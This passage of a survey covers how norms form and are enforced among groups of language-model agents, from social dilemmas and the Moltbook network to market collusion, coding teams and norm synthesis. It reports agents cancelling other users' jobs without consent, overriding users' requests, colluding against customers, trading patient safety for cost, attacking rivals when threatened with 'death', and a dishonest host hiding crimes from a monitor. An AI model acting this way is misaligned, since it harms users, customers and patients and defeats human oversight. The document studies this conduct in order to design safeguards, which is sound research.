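Five agents can discuss a law, but hundreds of assistants that share an online service may not know who the others are. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write selfish and collective strategies for social dilemmas, then turn those strategies into programs. In a population of 512 simulated users, users whose agents did badly tended to copy the choices of users whose agents did better.

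In groups of four, the populations ended up with 57–91% of the possible welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64, they ended up with only 4–23%, and most users chose selfish strategies. Group size changes the incentive to cooperate. In one game, each contribution of 1 unit doubles, and the group shares the result equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much by contributing. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, and they couldn't talk or punish. The experiment therefore measured what can go wrong without enforcement, but didn't test whether the agents would have enforced a norm if they could.

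*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in four environments. In one, which closely resembles the store, four to sixteen agents share one overnight budget of computing tokens, and each runs jobs for a different user. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent that served every user achieved 64% of the best possible outcome. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not.

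As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The agents were not leaving tokens for more important jobs in any organised way, though their inactivity could look like restraint to someone who counted only withdrawals. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, and teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when the leader was told to rank jobs by value.

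GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A norm against touching other users' jobs would protect individual users but might lower the group's total score, and a designer would have to decide which matters more.

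Written norms helped only partly. In another environment, agents put together a shared food order or booking in which one user had made a special request, such as having only a side dish. At least one agent overrode the request in 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model. Claude teams did better with house rules against overriding others or checking out early, but overrides continued. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that stopped an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages, so no agent had to hold another to the rule. With the check, Opus 5 teams kept the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without it.

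Instructions were enough in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. Telling every agent not to offer alternatives, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. These rules mostly concerned how each agent did its own job, so the agents had little need to police one another.

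Agents that run on the same model can also fail because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six chose resource A and at least two chose B. In one test, the agents in a group either all saw the same random number or each saw a different one. With different numbers, nine of 24 groups completed all eight jobs, although the total number of agents choosing A hardly changed (158 of 216, compared with 160 when the numbers were the same). The different numbers helped by leading agents in the same group to choose different resources. A convention about who uses which resource could do the same without any sanctions.

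### Complaints on a public network

Outside the laboratory, the best place to look for agents correcting one another has been Moltbook, a social network opened in January 2026 where only AI agents can post, though people can watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program on the owner's computer that by default checks Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows a list of steps from the site's server.

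In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for agents that cautioned others. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and 18.4% of 39,026 posts did. They counted a reply as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Such replies were more common under posts with instructions, but most replies were neutral, and more agents endorsed posts than warned against them.

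This is weak evidence of enforcement. Instructions often concern software, and an agent discussing software may mention risk without criticising anyone. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether agents carried out the instructions, so they couldn't tell whether the warnings had any effect.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer disapproval. On 9 February, a token-trading scheme flooded the site with 356,389 posts, 96% of that day's total, and some of them reached communities unrelated to trading. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in such communities, and 305 of these were complaints. Agents complained even in communities that the scheme had not reached. But the scheme produced about 600,000 posts over the month, or roughly 2,000 for each complaint, and the study does not show that a complaint persuaded any agent to stop.

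They also report that 130 of 189 larger communities had norms, by which they mean recurring kinds of post. A language model judged this from sample posts. A recurring format may be a norm, but unless other agents react when one departs from it, it could also result from similar models answering similar prompts.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains why complaints on Moltbook would have little effect. More than 91% of agents that started a thread never returned to it, so most would not have seen a rebuke there. The agents also kept no memory between sessions, so they could not have learned from one. They could downvote posts and comments, but only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

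The agents did respond to Moltbook's operators. Posting limits and content filters changed their behaviour immediately. They ignored advice to upvote good posts and stay on topic until the operators made this an explicit step in the agents' checklist. So although the site has no human members, it is better evidence for imposed norms than for emergent ones.

### Who gave the agents something to lose?

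A sanction works only if its target acts as if it has something to lose. Anagnou and Salge call this having a stake, and object that experimenters usually supply it. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their units. Horiguchi and colleagues set the points and also told the agents how vengeful to be. In both studies, high scorers then passed on their strategies or traits. In such setups, the payoffs largely determine the result, as older mathematical models would predict. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms when someone gives them a stake, but they don't show which norms the models would form without one. Hiding the game from the training data would address the objection about data leakage, but the experimenters would still be supplying the stake.

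Experiments on people also specify payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge reply that researchers already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what language models would treat as a stake. How much this gap in knowledge matters depends on the application. A trading program's owner gives it a profit to maximise, so an experiment with explicit payoffs may predict its behaviour quite well. Anagnou and Salge give the contrasting example of a purchasing agent whose owner wants a low price, but which may also try to help the seller's agent. That agent has no payoff table, and its training largely determines which goal it puts first.

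Training does seem to leave models with something at stake in a group. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing others argue for the opposite option. Five of the six models agreed with the others more often when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the others were colleagues they would keep working with. They behaved as if their standing in the group mattered to them, although the others were only text in a prompt and could not react.

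Language-model agents may also have a stake in survival. Masumori and Ikegami placed agents in a simulated world and gave them no goal but told them that they would die if their energy fell below zero. The agents reproduced without instructions, and when a task required crossing a deadly zone, only 33% of agents running on GPT-4o and several other models complied. Under extreme scarcity, agents running on the most aggressive models attacked others at rates of over 80%. Anagnou and Salge attribute this behaviour to the negative associations of death in the training data, not to a biological instinct. Although these attacks do not amount to norm enforcement, they suggest that the agents would respond to a threat to their energy.

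Evidence from Moltbook is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues found that popular agents tended to write more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one, and concluded that approval encourages agents to post. But an agent that ignored votes would show the same pattern if its most popular post happened to come early.

Anagnou and Salge propose three changes for future experiments. Some groups should receive instructions that let the agents decide what matters, while matched groups receive explicit payoffs. The difference would show what the models themselves contribute. Researchers should also compare each model before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can give a model a stake, as a designer might do deliberately with moral rewards. And the agents must be able to affect one another, which the simulated meeting did not allow. Throughout, researchers should measure what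 agents do, because a language model may apologise for a breach and then repeat it.

At the store, five assistants could each work for a different user, told only to be helpful. Each would see how much the others drew, remember earlier rounds and be able to refuse the others small favours, such as sharing a file. The prompt would not mention points, fairness or punishment. If some groups stopped overdrawing, the experimenters would rerun them with refusals disabled and keep metering the tap. If those groups then overdrew again, this would show that the refusals had sustained the restraint. If groups running the same model also settled on different rules, such as full restraint in one and taking turns in another, the model's training could not have fixed the rule in advance.

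## How do designed and learned norms compare on the same task, and how are they combined?

Most experiments so far tested only one approach, each on its own task, so their results are hard to compare. A few recent studies tested the same agents on the same task with and without designed rules, or under different kinds of rules.

### Two firms and a written ban

The market test in *Institutional AI* (January 2026) put language models in charge of two firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and a product's price falls as total output rises. Each firm makes two products and decides in every round how much of each to make.

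The test repeats an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms make the same two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. One firm makes the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is then 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms collude by dividing the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800.

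Dividing the market, like holding back at the store, takes restraint. A firm that broke the arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product would earn an extra 200 in that round. But here restraint benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

The researchers compared three conditions:

- *No rules.* The agents had a profit to maximise and nothing else to consider.
- *Written prohibition.* The prompt also contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division.
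- *Institution.* A program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Every round, a notice told the firms their standing and how to recover it.

Three models played in six pairings, three of which paired different models, with 15 runs per pairing in each condition. The researchers measured how unevenly each firm split its output between the products (specialisation) and how far one firm dominated each product (concentration). They calculated how much each measure exceeded the level expected without collusion, and combined the two results into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

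| | No rules | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in the severe tier | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The institution lowered the average tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and by 1.21 compared with the prohibition. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. Given Lin and colleagues' costs, the specialisation figures imply that the more specialised firm put about 82% of its output into one product without rules, 81% under the prohibition and 67% under the institution. A firm that did not collude would put in 64%.

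The institution reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition had mixed effects. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

These results probably overstate the institution's effect. Its program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, the same quantities the researchers used to measure collusion. The researchers also tuned its settings in trial runs and report no such tuning for the prohibition. The notices gave firms regular feedback, which may explain part of the effect. Still, 81 of the 90 runs under the institution led to at least one warning or sanction, so the notices alone seldom made firms comply.

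A high tier also does not always mean that customers lose. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each favoring a different product, total output of each product is 85 and its price is 57.5, which is lower than the price without collusion.

### Giving one agent the job

A group may ignore a standard for reasons other than self-interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that all worked toward the same goals. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight coders, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

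No program could meet both goals. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and catching 27 of them would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more, and teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and 5 points and 1 point with the two least capable models. On a second task, which traded misinformation against page views in a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

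Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, running most combinations of model and remedy about 30 times. A group chat, mutual review and even reviews focused on safety did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked on some models but not others. Having the manager write a safety specification before assigning the work also worked on only some models, and helped less. Only the two together reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents, though Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short on the recommender.

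In another version, every coder was prompted to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. These instructions were much the same as a safety lead's, but they did not close the gap. The result resembles second-order free riding, although the coders had nothing of their own to lose by checking.

To find out why the remedies worked, the researchers used a language model to check the transcripts of the sepsis runs for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically explained 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification seems to have made coders more cautious about their own parts. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams running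 on other companies' models may respond differently.

### Refusing or punishing

A third comparison had agents that broke the rules quite openly. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents running on a Grok model, which could punch, intimidate and steal from one another or set fire to buildings. Each condition had five runs of three simulated days:

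| Condition | Crimes | Crimes excluding the worst offender |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, certain proof once a victim or witness reports | 260 | 9 |
| Program refuses the act | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated reports against it as further conflict. In a follow-up, sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime within one simulated hour.

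Sanctions may still work on language models. The other nine agents committed fewer than half as many crimes under sanctions, although these numbers are small. The sanctions were also too weak. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, while a proven report took away 210. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so even if every report had been proven, the expected loss would have been 69 points, less than the gain.

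Refusal worked because the program blocked every tool the researchers had classed as a crime. Partial bans were less effective. In one run with quotas, agents that used up their intimidation quota started punching instead.

Refusal also depends on who runs the program. In another experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town and cheated. It let Anchor commit 71 crimes and upheld all 55 false reports it filed against other organisations' agents. Neither happened when each organisation checked a shared record for itself. The researchers had designed the record system they were testing, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the runs.

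They also cite CoopEval, a benchmark in which contracts and mediators sustained far more cooperation among language models than repeated play or reputation did. This comes close to a direct comparison of designed and emergent norms, because repetition and reputation are the usual explanations for how cooperation emerges without a designer.

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) tested learned rules at a simulated road junction. Cars that learned who should go first had an average travel time 18.55% lower than cars under traffic lights that responded to arriving vehicles, and 11.79% lower than cars under Silk, a system in which a central program proposes rules and the cars choose among them. However, the cars learned by colliding, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a road, and collisions became rare only after about 20,000 time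 steps.

### The four approaches side by side

None of these experiments included all four approaches. The following table therefore also draws on results from earlier sections:

| | Logical constraints | Soft terms | Imposed rules | Emergent norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed in advance | The rule, its exceptions and a test for every term. Even "eating a ghost" in Pac-Man needed a list of positions | What a breach is worth to the agents, or how many breaches are acceptable | What agents can do and what monitors can see. Finding a useful social law is NP-complete | Not the content, but designers usually supplied the rewards and the means of punishing |
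| Guarantee | Compliance in every run of the model, if the model and labels are right | At best an average. No StarCraft team met a limit of zero casualties | Refusal stopped every listed crime in the town. Fines left some collusion in the market | Eventual agreement in some games, but not on a good outcome |
| Unforeseen cases | The shield at the store lets the fire burn | The agent weighs the new gain against the old penalty, for better or worse | Refusal blocks useful acts too. After a fine, someone can review the case | Learners can adjust, as cars did when traffic changed. The frozen sanction classifier could not |
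| Resistance to self-interested agents | Agents can exploit exceptions, like the taxi that waited until evening to speed | Weak. Selfish agents can exploit guilty ones | Strong if agents can't alter the evidence. A guard that relied on a file's label failed 22 times in 384 | Weak unless punishment lasts. Axelrod's norm usually collapsed |
| Ease of inspection | High. Programs can find breaches and conflicts between rules | The weight is easy to read, but its effect needs testing. A casualty penalty of 1 won 97% of battles, and 5 won none | High with public rules and logs, but a dishonest host deleted crimes from its log | Low. The best model in NormGym followed an unstated rule in only 55.3% of tests |
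| Typical failure | A missing exception or a wrong label | A wrong weight. High collision penalties made agents move erratically | A loophole, an outdated rule or a dishonest operator | A stable but poor convention. Learners settled for 7 when 10 was possible |

Combining written rules with emergent norms is attractive because their weaknesses differ. Written rules are easy to inspect, but designers must know a lot in advance to write them. Emergent norms require little advance knowledge but are hard to inspect.

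### Turning collisions into rules

Norm synthesis is meant to combine the advantages of designed and learned norms. A program monitors the agents for conflicts, such as collisions, and writes explicit rules to prevent them. Rodriguez-Aguilar, Wooldridge and Vasconcelos helped develop an early system of this kind, IRON, in 2013. IRON checks whether conflicts occur when agents obey a rule and when they disobey it. It can drop a rule as unnecessary if agents can disobey it without causing conflicts.

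*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* adds a test of whether agents would want to follow the rules. One cycle at a junction works as follows:

1. *Detect a conflict.* One car arrives from the left and another from the right. Both drive on and collide.
2. *Describe the situation.* The program looks back one time step and records where the cars were and that both chose "go".
3. *Write candidate rules.* It can forbid "go" to neither car, to the car on the left, to the car on the right, or to both.
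4. *Hand them out.* Each rule goes to an equal share of the cars.
5. *Score them.* A car gets 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely.
6. *Spread the better rules.* Rules that score above average gain followers, and the others lose them.

Suppose there are only two rules, "never give way" and "the car on the left gives way", and half the cars follow one and half follow the other. A car is on the left in half of its encounters.

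A car that never gives way always collides when it is on the left, because neither rule stops the car on the right, so it scores 0 there. On the right, it gets through safely half the time and scores 0.5, for an average of 0.25. A car with the other rule scores 0.7 on the left, where it stops, and 0.5 on the right, for an average of 0.6.

The average over all cars is 0.425. The program calculates each rule's new share as its old share plus the old share times the difference between its score and this average:

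0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) = 0.5875

So 58.75% of cars now give way when they are on the left, and the next cycle starts from there.

The program supplied the candidate rules, and the choice among them came from the cars' experience. In 1,000 simulations with all the candidate rules, the cars took an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps each to settle. Where only one car needed to stop, 49% of runs ended with the left car giving way and 51% with the right.

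The outcome depends heavily on the score for stopping safely. If it is 0, the same as for a crash, the cars adopt "never give way" and the rules prevent no collisions. If it is 1, the same as for driving on, they adopt "always give way" and wait at the junction indefinitely. The method can only find rules that suit the agents' interests, and its developers suggest adding sanctions for cases where those interests differ from the system's goals.

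They also tested stability by introducing random alternative rules in 100 simulations, and the cars always returned to the original set. This may overstate how stable the rules were, because the formula as printed multiplies a rule's score by the share of cars using it. That makes no difference in the example above, but it would give any rare rule a low score, however well it worked.

Writing a separate rule for every situation soon produces a long rule book. In *Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use a central authority that looks for undesired states and writes a compact set of norms to avoid them. A general rule such as "give way to any approaching car" can replace several specific ones, but it also forbids more. Rules that work separately can also clash. "Stop if a car is on your left" and "stop if a car is on your right"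 would each prevent a collision, but together they stop both cars. According to Alcaraz, later systems weigh several objectives when they choose among rules, or let agents request a new one.

Other methods start from records of past behaviour, each labelled by whether the system met its objective. For example, if very fast cars always crash in the records, a program can derive a speed limit. The norm restricts speed rather than simply forbidding collisions, because a driver doesn't directly control whether a collision happens. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding a norm that fits such records is NP-complete, so automation does not remove the difficulty that designers face with social laws.

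All these methods need someone to define a conflict or an objective. Most that work while the agents are running also need a central program that can monitor what happens, as Morris-Martin and colleagues noted in 2020. If two agents collude in a way that harms a third party and nobody has listed this as a conflict, a synthesiser will not correct it.

### Encouraging a norm that has started to form

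A designer can also wait for a pattern to emerge among the agents before intervening. Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, divide this work into three steps: detecting a possible norm, evaluating it for individual agents and the system, and encouraging or discouraging it.

In the detection step, the operator might find in the store's log that three of the five agents have started taking turns drawing an extra unit. The operator then evaluates this pattern and finds that if all five took turns, every agent would be worse off than if none took extra. The operator therefore discourages the rotation, for example by fining extra draws, or adds a few agents that always hold back and shut out those that don't.

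Each step can go wrong. A log can show a regularity without showing why it persists. The benefit to the system may conflict with the benefit to its members. An established norm can be very hard to discourage. Haynes and colleagues give the example of duelling, which army officers still regarded as an obligation after the law banned it. The operator also has to repeat the evaluation from time to time, since a useful norm can become harmful when circumstances change.

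Once a norm has proved useful, the operator can write it down. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that unwritten rules are uncertain, slow to change and inefficiently enforced, and that legal systems address this with further rules that specify what counts as a law, how to change it and who decides whether someone has broken it. A log and a fine provide only part of this, so the operator would also need a procedure for amendments and appeals. Morris-Martin and colleagues listed converting social norms into legal ones as a topic for future research.

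### Right of way with a guilt term

The cars that outperformed the traffic lights combine learning with a soft term. Each car starts with no preference between going and stopping in a given situation, then learns a value for each action. The better action gradually becomes an obligation or a prohibition. Departing cars pass their experience to new arrivals travelling in the same direction, so the norm outlasts the cars that learned it.

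With equal traffic on both roads, north–south cars gained the right of way in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in the other 492. When north–south traffic was 30% heavier, the cars learned to give it priority, which reduced the average delay. When the researchers later reversed the traffic imbalance, the right of way reversed after about 6,000 time steps, whereas the first norm had taken about 25,000 to emerge.

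A fixed right of way can leave a car on the quieter road waiting for a long time, so Mashayekhi and colleagues added a version of the guilt term that Hughes and colleagues used in the orchard games. A car that has waited *d* time steps gets a delay score of d^1.1, capped at 6. If a car has the right of way but another car's score is more than 4 above its own, it subtracts half of the difference beyond 4 from the value of going. For example, if the other car has waited five steps and this one has not waited, the other's score is 5.87 and the value of going falls by 0.5 × (5.87 − 4), or about 0.94. After enough such encounters, going is worth less than stopping, and the car learns to yield to cars that have waited too long.

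The number of cars that waited six steps, the longest delay, fell from 650 to 425. This made the delays fairer without increasing the average.

The cars learned the right of way, but the designers supplied the concern for others. They switched it on only after the right of way had settled, because otherwise the system might never have stabilised. Each car also needs data on how long the others have waited. If cars reported their own waiting times, a selfish one could exaggerate its wait and drop its own guilt term.

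### Should designers fix the content or the enforcement?

A designer who combines designed and learned norms has to decide which part of a norm to leave to the agents. The designer could write the rule and let agents learn to enforce it, or build the enforcement and let agents settle on the rule.

Designers have reason to fix the content of norms because learners may agree on bad ones. Darius and colleagues warn that emergent norms can be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and several experiments support this. Ungoverned firms divided their market, and some groups of berry planters settled on a colour that none of them preferred. *Governance by Design* argues that emergent norms also stay unreliable and invisible to human overseers unless an institution formalises them. If the content is fixed, overseers at least know what the agents are supposed to do, and nearby agents may catch breaches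 that a central monitor would miss.

Agents are not good at enforcing norms. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to punish breaches of a taboo only because the environment rewarded them for it, and the coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams neglected checks even though they lost nothing by checking.

The opposite arrangement, in which agents make the rules and something else enforces them, avoids this weakness. In the self-governing fishery, the agents wrote laws and software applied them. At the junction, the cars followed the rule because breaking it risked a crash. They could also change the rule when traffic changed, whereas a designer would have had to foresee the change or notice it in time.

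But reliable enforcement also makes bad rules more effective. If the two firms could write binding laws for their market, they might well agree that neither may make the other's cheaper product, and software would stop either from breaking that rule. The sanction classifier had the same flaw, since it rewarded agents for punishing whatever the group already punished.

On present evidence, it is riskier to let the agents enforce norms than to let them choose the norms' content. Whether they should choose the content depends mainly on who would suffer from a bad choice. Cars can decide for themselves which road has priority, because it matters little to anyone else as long as they agree. But someone other than the agents should set limits on how two firms divide a market or how a team of coders weighs safety against cost, because the affected customers and patients have no say in those decisions.

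A designer can also set some of the rules and leave the rest to the agents. The store's operator could fix the total at five units per round and meter the tap, but let the agents decide who gets a unit that one of them doesn't need. In a drought, the agents could vote for a lower total but not a higher one.
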